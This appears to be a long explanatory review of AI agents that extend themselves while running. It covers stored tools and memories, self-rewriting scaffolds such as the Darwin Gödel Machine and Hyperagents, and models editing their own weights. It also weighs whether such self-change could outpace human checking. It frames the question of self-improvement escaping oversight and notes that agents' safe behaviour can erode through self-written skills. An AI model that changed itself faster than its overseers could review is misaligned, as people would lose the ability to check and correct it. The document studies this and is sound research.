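# AI Systems That Extend Their Own Abilities While Running, and Whether They Can Outpace Human Oversight

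## What it means for a running AI system to extend itself

Runtime self-extension is a change that an AI system makes to itself while in use and that lets it do something it could not do before. The system might write a small program and keep it as a tool, store a lesson from a failed task, edit the code that surrounds its neural network, or alter the network itself. Researchers have built working examples of all four. Discussions of these examples often include the much stronger claim that such a system could improve faster than people can check it. How much the examples support that claim depends on what the system changes and how long the change lasts.

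### The parts of a system

Most AI systems that now do work for people, such as fixing software or answering customers, are built around a large language model. This base model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one piece at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. During training, developers adjust the weights repeatedly, stopping when the outputs are good enough.

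A base model alone keeps nothing from one request to the next. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a "stateless inference engine". Any continuity a user notices comes from the scaffold (some researchers call it a harness), which is everything around the model. The paper divides the scaffold into prompts (standing instructions), memory (stored text, with rules for updating and finding it), tools (outside programs the model can call, such as a search engine) and control logic, which fixes the order of steps and enforces limits. An agent is a model and its scaffold working through a task together, usually in many steps.

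An ordinary system stays the same between releases because its normal operation doesn't change its weights or its scaffold. It only reads the weights when it answers a question. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that improving a model again takes another training run, which requires specialists and computing clusters. The scaffold is ordinary text and code, so it would be easier to change, but *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (Fang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found that most agents kept a fixed design after deployment. For example, when a company launched a product or changed a policy, engineers had to reconfigure its customer-service agent by hand.

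### The update rule

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, put self-change into a compact form. They write the whole agent as Π. It consists of models, context (prompts and memory), tools, and an architecture, meaning the workflow that connects the rest. The agent works on a task and leaves a record τ of what it observed and did. It also receives feedback r, which can be a score, an error message or a written comment. A strategy f turns these into a new agent:

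Π′ = f(Π, τ, r)

Repeating the step after every task produces a sequence of agents, Πⱼ₊₁ = f(Πⱼ, τⱼ, rⱼ). The designer aims to choose the f that maximizes total performance across all tasks. Most components will probably stay the same at any one step. A change to one component is enough, provided the next task runs on Π′.

In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) call the mechanism that carries out f the improver. It proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. Gao and colleagues use the same f at every step, but Liu and colleagues give the improver its own version number because a system may change its improver too.

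*The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) mentions an agent that sends a request to another program with the date in the wrong format. Suppose the agent books meeting rooms. At the start, Π holds a frozen model, a standing instruction, an empty memory and one booking tool. A user asks for a room on 5 March, the agent sends "5 March", and the booking program returns an error. The record τ contains the request and the failed attempt, and the error message is the feedback r. Then f runs. A separate component, which the framework calls the Reflector Agent, reads the record, identifies the cause and writes a one-line lesson: give dates as year, month, day. The scaffold stores that line in long-term memory.

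Π′ differs from Π by one line of text. A week later, a different user asks for a room in a new conversation. The scaffold searches its memory for entries that resemble the new task, finds the lesson and places it in the model's input before the request. The model now produces the right format, although its weights have not changed. If the line is deleted, the failure can return.

The rule doesn't specify which component changes, and the surveys classify systems mainly by that. Gao and colleagues ask what changes, when (during a task or between tasks), how (through rewards, imitation, or populations of competing variants) and where (in a general agent or a specialised one, such as an agent for medicine). Ren and colleagues use a simpler division between the model and the scaffold. This division matters in practice because changes to the scaffold tend to be quick and easy to undo, while changes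 to the weights take longer, use more computation and affect behaviour broadly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds a scale of risk. Choosing among existing skills ranks as low and lasts for one session, writing a new skill ranks as medium and persists, and retraining the weights ranks as very high and "permanent". "Permanent" is an overstatement, since anyone who kept a copy of the old weights can restore them.

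Liu and colleagues also ask where the feedback comes from. It may come from people, the environment (for example, whether the code ran), another AI model acting as a judge, or a feedback mechanism that changes with experience. The source of feedback probably matters more for oversight than which component changes. A system that edits only its own prompt but also grades those edits involves less human judgement than one whose weights change after a person has rated every answer.

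### What does not count

Gao and colleagues set three conditions for a self-evolving agent. The change must come from the agent's own experience, it must persist and alter behaviour, and the system must initiate at least some of the learning itself. They require only that the change be meant to improve performance, whereas runtime self-extension requires that the system be able to do something new afterwards. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers robots and simulated bodies, is similarly strict and requires each change to pass an acceptance metric.

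Learning within one conversation does not meet the persistence condition. The booking agent could have seen the error, tried another format and succeeded, but it would have adapted only within that task. Ren and colleagues distinguish a task's temporary state, such as working notes and intermediate plans, from the configuration that carries over to the next task. They add that a network's processing of input text is mathematically similar to a temporary change in its weights. A change to text or weights therefore counts only if the system keeps it. This distinction is harder to apply to very long tasks. An agent that rewrites its notes throughout a month-long project may behave quite differently by the end, even though it is still on the same task.

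Elicitation is harder to distinguish from self-extension. It means getting a model to show an ability it already had, for example through a better prompt. If an engineer finds that a model does better at arithmetic when told to check each step, the model itself hasn't changed. If the system finds that prompt and keeps it, the system has changed itself and will succeed where it used to fail, even though the base model had the ability all along. The date lesson is arguably a case of this, since nearly any current model can write a date as year, month, day. Anyone who claims a new ability therefore has to specify whether the base model or the whole system gained it. For the whole system, the natural comparison is a frozen control, a copy that gets the same tasks and computing budget but cannot change itself.

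An update by the developer's staff can look the same from outside as a system extending itself. For example, a company might collect ratings from users, train the model on them and release a new version. The product has learned from use, but people chose the data and when to train on it. Gao and colleagues distinguish the two cases by the "locus of autonomy", meaning who or what starts the training, since the training algorithm may be the same in both.

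Much of the public argument about self-improvement concerns AI-assisted research. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026 describes companies using AI agents to write code, fix research infrastructure and run experiments for the next generation of models. It notes that people often reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for the full automation of this process. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in that term refers to, and cites Anthropic's statement that its model Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code. Writing that code did not change the Claude model that wrote it, so any gain went to a successor.

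The two sources define recursive improvement differently. Liu and colleagues call an improvement recursive when it changes whatever is doing the improving, whether or not anyone builds a new model. Their definition would include a running agent that rewrites its own procedure for learning lessons, but the institute's would not. A laboratory that automated all its research would meet the institute's definition even if every model it deployed stayed frozen.

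### Cases near the edge

An agent that cannot read a certain type of file might find a free program that can and install it. The agent has then changed its own set of tools and can do a job it could not do before. Ren and colleagues treat such one-off "installer" skills as self-improvement, because their value lies in what they leave behind. That seems right, provided the program stays installed after the task ends. But it is little evidence of how far the system could go alone, because other people wrote the program and the agent only installed it.

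A saved note does not always count as self-extension. If no later task opens it, the agent has not changed. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that keeping a polished piece of work does not improve the agent unless something reusable also changed. If the scaffold does retrieve the note, whether it counts depends on its content. "The customer's name is Ana" supplies a fact, and using it to greet Ana is hardly a new ability. The date lesson lets the agent complete a request it used to get wrong. The boundary between the two is not sharp, but a definition that admitted every stored fact would make almost any product with a memory feature a self-extending system.

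Whether an AI system extends itself by changing another model depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, reports that researchers at MIT had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edit the weights of a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Changing about 0.016% of the small model's weights raised its score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. Astra edited Qwen, so neither model extended itself. But if one product contained both models, with Qwen handling the arithmetic and Astra free to edit it overnight, the product as a whole would be extending itself. Anyone who claims self-extension ought therefore to define the system's boundary first.

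The surveys differ on how to classify automatic retraining, such as a pipeline that retrains a model every night on the day's records without an engineer watching. Ren and colleagues would include it, even if an external program does the training, because the agent's own behaviour generated the data. Gao and colleagues would call it "passive" if the schedule alone triggers the learning. Ren and colleagues' broader definition is more useful for studying oversight, since no person makes or approves the individual change.

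### From proof to testing

The idea is much older than language models. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, I. J. Good (1962), a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, proposed teaching a machine how it was built and then asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He added that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself, and that the way around this was "permitting the machine to improve itself, for example, by becoming larger". Only the second approach is self-extension, because the first produces a successor. Good's guess for the date was 1978.

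Good's better-known argument came in 1965. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. It is hard to dispute that such a machine could design better ones, but an explosion also requires that each improvement not make the next so much harder that progress stalls. The growth equations that economists and AI researchers now use are largely attempts to make that premise precise. The argument also starts from a machine that already beats people at everything, which no present self-extending system does. Good called this machine the last invention people need ever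 make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. An article in Gizmodo points out that people who quote the line often omit the condition.

Good gave no mechanism, but the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave an exact one in *Gödel Machines* (2003). A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. Its axioms describe the hardware, the rewards and costs, whatever is known about the environment, and the machine's own initial code. The searcher generates candidate rewrites of that code together with proofs, until it proves that making a particular rewrite now leads to higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. Expected utility is typically the expected sum of rewards from the present moment t to the end of the machine's life T, or E[r(t) + … + r(T)]. The machine then executes the rewrite, which may replace any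 of its code, including the proof searcher. Leaving the code alone includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so the proof also establishes that rewriting now has higher expected utility than waiting.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that the guarantee excludes some good rewrites. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements have no proof within a given formal system, so even a machine with unlimited resources must pass over some improvements. A realistic machine also cannot use any improvement that it fails to prove within its limits of time and memory. For an agent built on a language model, that would rule out nearly every change, because nobody has axioms from which to prove, for example, that a reworded prompt will help next month's customers.

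Later builders therefore make the change, run some tasks and keep it if the score goes up. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 coding agent that rewrites its own program, is named for this use of trial and selection in place of proof. Testing works on changes that no one could prove useful, but it makes judging the results the hard part. Ren and colleagues recall that EURISKO, a 1980s program that modified its own problem-solving rules, depended heavily on its user to interpret the results and prune the unproductive ones. A Gödel machine must prove from its axioms that each self-change is worth making, but a test covers only a sample of tasks, so a change can pass and still be useless or harmful elsewhere.

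### Four claims in one

Four claims, each needing its own evidence, make up the statement that a running AI system could improve itself faster than people can check it.

1. The system changes itself. The evidence is a comparison of its components before and after, with a log showing that no person made the change.
2. It gains real ability. This takes held-out tasks, which the system could not see or use while it was changing itself, and a frozen control for comparison.
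3. The gains compound, so that one improvement makes the next easier, larger or faster. Better scores on tasks are not enough. Over several rounds, the later versions have to be better at improving.
4. The changes come faster than people can check them. This compares two rates: how often changes that matter arrive, and how long people need to notice a change, evaluate it, decide on it and act.

The experiment by Fan and colleagues shows that a model can change itself without becoming more capable. They gave models of several sizes access to their own weights, along with the means to run and test themselves. A model with 9 billion weights submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The best edit by a model with 27 billion weights raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 mathematics problems it had not seen. Even here, elicitation is hard to rule out. Many of the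 model's original failures were repetitive answers that ran on until they hit the length limit, and the edit made those rarer, so some of the gain may be ability the model already had.

The accuracy of the 27-billion-parameter model in use never fell over eight sessions, but the gains did not compound, because every session started from the original weights and an improved model never produced further improvements. The sessions that produced the largest gains took a few hours each on a single graphics processor. Nobody measured how long a competent outsider would need to check one of the edits for side effects, so we can't say whether a few hours is fast or slow by comparison.

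*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction across the wider literature. Existing studies show that some systems retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones, but the studies do not establish that improvement reliably accelerates.

Changes can come faster than people can check them even without compounding, so that finding would not settle whether oversight can keep up. A system that made hundreds of trivial edits a day could overwhelm its reviewers, who would have to look at the edits to learn that they were trivial. Gains could also compound for years at a pace that people follow comfortably. The AI Security Institute warns that speed-ups in research inside AI companies could outpace the ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards. That warning applies to a running system only if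 its changes also outpace checking.

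## Writing new tools and remembering what worked

The simplest way for a running system to extend itself is to add to its scaffold, by saving programs it can rerun or notes it can reread, without changing the base model.

### From a failed task to a stored tool

An agent that can use a computer's command line can write, save and run its own programs. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) tested agents on 330 tasks in ServiceNow, a platform for managing IT support. When restricted to a catalogue of 83 ready-made tools, the four models tested completed between 11.5% and 18.5% of the tasks. Many tasks needed an operation that the catalogue lacked. With a command line, the same models could write their own code to operate the platform, and they completed between 73.6% and 79.1%.

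*Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that wrote a tool because it was stuck. The agent was fixing a bug in software for cataloguing books, whose test records were in MARC format. Some MARC files are binary, so the usual commands for displaying text are little help. The agent wrote a short Python program that opened a MARC file with the project's own code and printed the record in readable form. It could then see what the test files contained and judge whether a fix was right.

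That agent did not keep its program after the job. Suppose it had a library for its tools. Before saving the program, the agent would test it on a record whose contents it already knew, perhaps one for a book in French. If the output matched those contents, the scaffold would save the program under a name, with a description such as "prints the title and languages in a MARC record". If a user reported a month later that imported books showed the wrong language, the scaffold would show the model the descriptions of its stored tools, the model would pick the MARC reader, and the agent would start by running it. If the program crashed on a newer kind of record, the agent would repair it and save the new version.

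Researchers usually call such a stored item a skill. It may be a program, a written procedure, or both. Its description matters because in Anthropic's widely used Agent Skills format, the model at first receives only the names and descriptions of skills, and opens a skill's full file only if the skill appears relevant.

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) measured how much storing programs helps a model solve ARC puzzles, in which the solver uses a few examples to infer the rule that turns one grid into another. Puzzles returned after a gap with new grids, so the solver could reuse the old rule but not the old answer. Each wrong answer or extra example added one penalty point, and a failed puzzle received the maximum of 16. One system asked the model for a Python program, kept it if it reproduced the examples, and ran it first when the puzzle returned. Compared with a version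 that stored nothing, this system received 65% fewer penalty points on familiar puzzles with Qwen3.5-9B and 81% fewer with GLM-5.3 Flash. Saving only the old examples, without a program, reduced the penalty by 37% and 44%, respectively. On new puzzles, the stored programs reduced it by 3% and 5%, too little to distinguish from zero.

### Live-SWE-agent

Live-SWE-agent, the system behind the MARC example, fixes bugs in real software projects. Xia and colleagues built it from mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines whose only tool is the command line, by changing its messages to the model in two places. In the opening instructions, they explain how to write a tool, note that it need not be general, and tell the agent to build at least a simple file editor. The agent also gets a short message after every command, with a request to review its work and decide whether a new tool would help.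 The agent writes each tool as a Python script and can revise it during the job.

Some of these tools are modest improvements on ordinary commands. The standard command for replacing text reports success even when the text isn't there, so an agent can continue as if it had made the edit. One editor that the agent wrote prints a warning when the text is missing. Another script searches files written in the Go programming language for definitions and references, and the agent used it to solve a problem that the best earlier system had failed to solve.

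The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports from real projects. The comparison below is close to a frozen control because mini-SWE-agent is the same scaffold without the instructions to make tools.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 59.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% |

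Live-SWE-agent's 77.4% with Gemini 3 Pro was the highest score on the benchmark's leaderboard in November 2025, but most of that came from the model, which scored 74.2% without making any tools. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731 problems, Live-SWE-agent solved 45.8%. With the same model, SWE-agent, which has nearly 7,000 lines of code and comes with tools designed by people, solved 43.6%. The lead is small, but it suggests that an agent can make tools about as good as the ones people design for it.

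In a smaller experiment on 50 problems, Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 62% without tool creation, 64% with only the opening instructions, and 76% with the repeated reminders added. The 14-point gain amounts to seven problems and probably overstates the method's benefit, since the same model gained only 4.8 points on the full set of 500. The reminders may well matter, but 50 problems are too few to tell how much.

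Live-SWE-agent discards its tools when each task ends. Xia and colleagues list saving them as future work, and *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) says the agent reuses tools mainly in later steps of the same issue. Live-SWE-agent falls short of runtime self-extension because nothing it makes persists. Its results are evidence that models can write useful tools while they work, but they don't show whether those tools would help on later tasks.

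### Voyager and its successors

Voyager, an agent that played the video game Minecraft in 2023, kept the tools it wrote. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, treats it as the standard example of a self-evolving skill library. Voyager wrote each skill as code, ran it in the game, and saved it only if it worked, indexing it by a description in plain English. New skills could build on old ones. Minecraft suits this method unusually well because the game immediately shows whether a program worked.

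The idea spread slowly at first. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) assembles 124 papers on changing skill libraries and related work: two from 2023, none from 2024, 19 from 2025 and 103 from the first five months of 2026. Later systems store written procedures as well as code, and some share them. *SkillClaw* (2026) describes a service that collects records from many users' agents, revises a common library and sends the new version to every agent, so a failure in one person's session can change how everyone else's agents behave. People also publish skills for others to install. *Lost in Implicit Routing* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) cites a count of public listings that rose from 2,179 to 40,285 in less than three weeks.

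Self-written skill libraries can grow quickly. The agent in *Memento-Skills* (2026) began with five skills and had 235 after working through questions from eight academic fields. But the number of skills is a poor measure of ability. *SoK* reports that on SkillsBench, a test of how much skills help, skills that models wrote for themselves lowered scores by 1.3 percentage points on average. *Library Drift* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites the same benchmark as showing no change from self-written skills and a gain of 16.2 points from skills that people had curated. In *SkillLearnBench* (2026), self-written skills did improve agents, but the best method closed only about 45% of the gap between having no skills and having human-written ones.

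*SoK* attributes Voyager's better record to automatic checking. A system that writes skills without running them has no way to discard the bad ones, and most office work doesn't provide feedback as quick and clear as a game's.

### How a memory forms and changes

A memory entry usually holds something the agent learned about how to act. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes this kind of learning in an agent that handles requests at a simulated bank. The agent can search about 700 policy documents, but the rules are complicated and it often fails. After each conversation, it learns whether the outcome was correct. In one version of the experiment, it also receives the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

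The agent then condenses the conversation into one rule of the form "when this happens, do that", copying any decisive names and amounts exactly. If it knows only that it failed, it may record what to avoid but must not guess at the right answer. The entry also includes a question that a future agent might ask in the same situation, and later searches mainly match against that question. Other parts of the scaffold reject malicious or worthless entries, merge duplicates, reconcile contradictions and prune entries that have decayed, all without human curation. Agents rate the entries they use, which affects how high those entries rank in later searches.

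Each of the 97 tasks came up four times. When told only whether it had succeeded, the agent using Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often as a copy without memory. When told the answer after a failure, it succeeded 2.6 times as often and solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the copy never solved. The first result is better evidence of learning, because the agent had to find the solutions itself instead of being given answers to tasks it would see again. The researchers work for The Memory Company and were testing the company's own memory system.

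### Evidence from products in use

The strongest measurement from real work in 2026 comes from Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant. GitHub (2026) describes a memory that its agents fill while working on a project. In one example, an agent reviewing a change notices that the same version number appears in three files. It records that the three must match, why, and which line in each file contains the number. When an agent later starts work on the project, the scaffold adds the most recent entries to its prompt. The agent is supposed to check the cited lines before relying on an entry. If the code has changed, the agent saves a corrected entry. If the entry still holds and proves useful, the agent saves it again with a new date. GitHub deletes entries after 28 days.

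GitHub compared developers' results with and without this memory. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memories and 83% when it did not. Positive feedback on the review agent's comments rose from 75% to 77%. GitHub puts the probability of differences this large arising by chance below 0.00001. The test had a control group, and the judges were developers doing real work, which no benchmark can offer. Still, a merge shows only that a developer accepted a change, and much of what Copilot stores is knowledge of one project. The test also compares memory with no memory, so it doesn't show whether the advantage grows as entries accumulate. In March 2026 GitHub turned the feature on by default for individual paying users. Project owners can review and delete their project's memories.

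*Sports Agent* (2026) has the best figures on change over time. It covers a deployed system that answers questions about sports data. Over 30 versions, the system's prompts and skills changed in response to failures, and its score on a fixed test set rose from 78.2 to 89.0. All of the gain came by version 19, when the score peaked at 89.5.

### Where libraries fail

A stored skill is useless if the agent doesn't open it. Liu, Chen and Zhang gave agents 82 tasks along with the skills each one required, then added irrelevant skills from a public market. The agents opened 73.6% of the skills they needed when nothing was added, but only 27.4% when 1,000 irrelevant skills were added. In about half of the runs with 1,000 added, they opened no skills at all. They rarely opened a wrong one. *Skill-Use* (2026) found the same pattern in a separate test.

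When asked only to choose skills from the full list, without doing the task, the models still picked 73.9% of the right ones. The trouble arose when they had to choose skills while doing the task. Adding a separate step that chooses up to five skills before work begins recovers much of the loss. With 1,000 irrelevant skills present, it raised the success rate of the model GLM-5 from 42.7% to 58.5%. Adding even 100 irrelevant skills cut the share of needed skills that agents opened by 16 to 25 percentage points, and libraries that agents write themselves already reach that size. The skills in those libraries may be harder to tell apart than a random sample from a market, because they come from similar tasks.

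A misleading note in the prompt doesn't cause a crash, but it makes the agent fail slightly more often. Zhang and colleagues tested a remedy on programming problems that Claude Opus 4.7 often got wrong. They gave every skill a score, (successes − failures) / uses, and retired any skill that scored −0.1 or lower after at least 100 uses. They also capped the library at 50 skills. Over 100 rounds, success on held-out problems rose from 25.8% to 58.4%. When they judged skills after only 20 uses, they retired good ones that had failed by chance. The library shrank to two skills, and performance ended slightly below where it began.

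All of their variations kept some form of both the cap and the retirement rule, so the experiment shows that waiting longer before retiring skills works better than retiring them quickly, but not whether retiring skills works better than keeping them all. The score is also crude because it compares a skill's successes with its failures, rather than comparing the agent's success rate with and without the skill. A skill that raised success on hard problems from 26% to 40% would score −0.2, and the rule would retire it.

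Revising entries can also make them worse. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes successive edits to a rule for extracting numbers from documents. One edit told the agent to keep units, a later one told it to drop units already in the question, and a third changed how it handled currency, each to suit the latest case. In a spreadsheet task, a single skill grew to 50 rules and 2,930 words, with some rules about particular cells. Removing a bad entry may not undo the damage either. Zhou and colleagues point out that a defective skill can influence the skills the agent writes after it, and these remain after the original is removed. An agent's safe behaviour can also erode in this way.

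The base model also limits what goes into the library and how well the agent uses it. With Live-SWE-agent's instructions, the small model GPT-5-Nano fell from 44% to 14% on the 50-problem set, because it misunderstood the purpose of making tools and often got stuck in a loop. In *ContinualSkillBench*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o, the weakest model they tested, stored more skills than stronger models and reused them less. Notes from a stronger model don't always help. When GLM wrote notes for the weaker Qwen in Continual-ARC, Qwen saved at most 6% on familiar puzzles. The saving rose to 34% only when both models also had expert instructions on how to store and use programs.

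### New ability or elicitation

A sceptic could say that all of this is elicitation. The base model wrote every tool and lesson, so it already had the ability, and the library only saves it from repeating the work. Some of the evidence fits this view. Guan and colleagues tested agents on series of tasks in law, finance and healthcare, and found that experience helped but turning it into skills added nothing on average. Across two models, agents averaged 0.465 when they started each task afresh, 0.568 when they maintained a skill library, and 0.569 when they only kept their earlier conversations and feedback in view.

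The objection holds for the base model but is weaker for the whole system. A model that can't make sense of a binary file by reading it can run a program that decodes the file. If the model can write that program reliably, a frozen control with a command line could write it again, and storing it saves only time and money. But if the model succeeds only once in ten attempts, the frozen control will keep failing about nine tasks in ten, while a system that recognises the one success and keeps the program can handle nearly every later task of that kind. Because stored tools can call one another, a library could also grow to include programs too long for the model to write within a single task.

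Some memories contain information that was never in the model's weights, such as which three files in a company's private code must be kept consistent. No prompt could elicit that fact without stating it. The system has learned something, although the knowledge came from the project or from whoever corrected the system.

So a library can add real ability to the whole system, but the measured gains are mostly on tasks close to the ones that produced them. Continual-ARC's stored programs barely helped with unfamiliar puzzles. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) describes an agent that learned to operate the image editor GIMP and built up 27 skills. In 43.3% of its recorded skill requests, the agent fetched a skill that came from a different task, which hints at wider use. It is unclear from the logs whether the borrowed skill changed what the agent did next. One skill was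 revised repeatedly, and the system accepted every revision, but the task it was for succeeded in only two of 35 rounds.

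## Programs that rewrite themselves and their own improver

A stored skill gives an agent something new to use, but it doesn't change the program that determines when to call the model, how to run a tool and what to do after an error. That program is also code, so an agent that can fix bugs in other people's software can usually edit it.

### How an agent edits the code that runs it

An agent's scaffold is a folder of code files, often written in Python, that the computer loads into memory when the agent starts. The agent can therefore edit the files without disturbing the running copy, and the changes take effect at the next start. Editing a duplicate of the folder is safer, because a bad edit to the original could leave the agent unable to make any more edits, including one to fix the mistake.

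*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an early system called Gödel Agent, which reads its current code, measures its performance, patches the code as it runs and calls itself again. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) edits its own files, and the version with the best test score makes the next edit.

The simplest case is the Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP. It takes any program and a way of scoring it, and uses a language model to look for a better version. Its designers then gave it its own code to improve. According to *Dalek* (2026), average performance rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 and fell with a weaker model.

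### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) began with one simple coding agent. In the main experiment, the agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights never changed. Its two tools were a command line and an editor that could only show or overwrite whole files. The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only this one, and repeats five steps.

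1. **Choose a parent.** The machine draws an agent from the archive at random, with better odds for agents that score well and have few working children.
2. **Diagnose failures.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, along with the benchmark's hidden tests and their results. It proposes one improvement and writes it up as a request to a software engineer.
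3. **Edit the code.** The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. **Test the child.** The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. On the main benchmark, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140.
5. **Store it.** If the child runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive with its score. Otherwise the machine discards it.

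A child does not have to beat its parent to be stored, so most of the selection happens in the first step. The chance of choosing an agent is proportional to

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is its number of working children. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. After nine working children its weight is 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solves only 20%. The machine therefore keeps returning to weaker agents that it has barely tried.

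This matters because a useful edit may not raise an agent's score right away. Two ancestors of the best agent in the main run scored below their own parents. One edit replaced whole-file overwriting with a command that swaps one passage for another and fails if the original passage is missing or appears more than once. Many later agents built on this edit. Other edits made the agent attempt a problem several times and had a model pick the best attempt.

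### What 80 rounds produced

On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real bug reports used to test Live-SWE-agent, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% over 80 iterations. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, the agents attempted tasks with the cheaper model o3-mini. Their best score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark.

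The drop from 38.0% to 30.7% is unsurprising, because a search that picks the top scorer among dozens of agents on a few tasks will favour agents that were lucky or happen to suit those tasks. The SWE-bench figure is probably somewhat high too, since it comes from the tasks used in the search.

Some of the improvements did carry over to other tasks and models, though. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced its model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent with the same model. The agent from the Polyglot run transferred less well. With either of two Claude models in place of o3-mini, it beat the starting agent by only about one percentage point on Polyglot.

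The researchers also ran versions of the machine with one part removed or changed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always chooses the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row is the most relevant to self-improvement. In that version the archive still grows and the agents still get better at fixing bugs, but the agent doing the editing never changes. It gained 19 of the full machine's 30 percentage points on SWE-bench, so self-improvement in the stricter sense can account for at most the other 11. The later agents seem to have been better editors, since 51.3% of the full machine's children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every edit. But the full machine cost about twice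 as much to run. The researchers report repeat runs only for the full machine on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

Some of the gain may also come from spending more on each task. Almost any agent scores higher when it makes several attempts and the best one is chosen. This technique, called test-time scaling, was already known to researchers, and the system produced agents that use it. Its better agents cost more to run, although some expensive ones did worse than cheaper ones.

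*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compared automatically rewritten scaffolds with plain test-time scaling on equal budgets. According to *Dalek*, the rewritten scaffolds did not consistently perform better, and they transferred poorly to held-out tasks. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) likewise found that overfitting or test-time scaling explained a large share of the gain in many settings. Giving the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent the same computing budget per task as its best agent would settle whether its gains come from the rewriting or from extra computing, but the published comparisons do not include that test.

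Later systems have scored much higher. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites one that scored 78.3% on a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified and 93.3% on Polyglot. That system used a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so the difference in scores doesn't show how much better its self-editing was.

### Improving at a task and improving at improving

An agent has become better at improving agents if, given the same starting agent and the same effort, it produces a better successor than its earlier version would have. Fixing more bugs than before shows only that it has improved at a task. The Darwin Gödel Machine measures only task performance. It relies on the assumption that a better coder should also be better at editing itself, because editing an agent is a coding job.

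The assumption is reasonable for coding, but even there the connection is loose. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor system, chooses parents by estimating how well their descendants will do. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) explains that this is because an agent's current score does not always match its potential for further self-improvement. The assumption has little support for other kinds of work, since learning to write better poems would not make an agent better at rewriting its own program.

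The diagnosis step also limits the machine, because o1 follows a prompt that people wrote and the machine cannot edit. Under this prompt, o1 summarises the log, lists possible improvements to the agent's coding ability, and chooses one that would help with any software project. Every child therefore begins with a proposed coding improvement, which is the wrong starting point if the task is reviewing scientific papers.

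*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this step editable. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which is the improver. The archive works as before, but the improver now both diagnoses problems and edits the code, including its own. Its first version is deliberately crude. It receives the location of the code and of past test results, the number of iterations left, and one instruction, "Modify any part of the codebase".

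The improvers added several features that nobody had asked for. In one run, the improver built a memory file and recorded that generation 55 had reviewed papers accurately but too harshly, while generation 64 was less accurate but better balanced. Generation 66 then accepted 94% of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52%. The improver traced the problem to an earlier edit that had gone too far and wrote stricter criteria for rejection. Other improvers kept a history of scores, checked for lopsided answers or planned bolder changes when many iterations remained.

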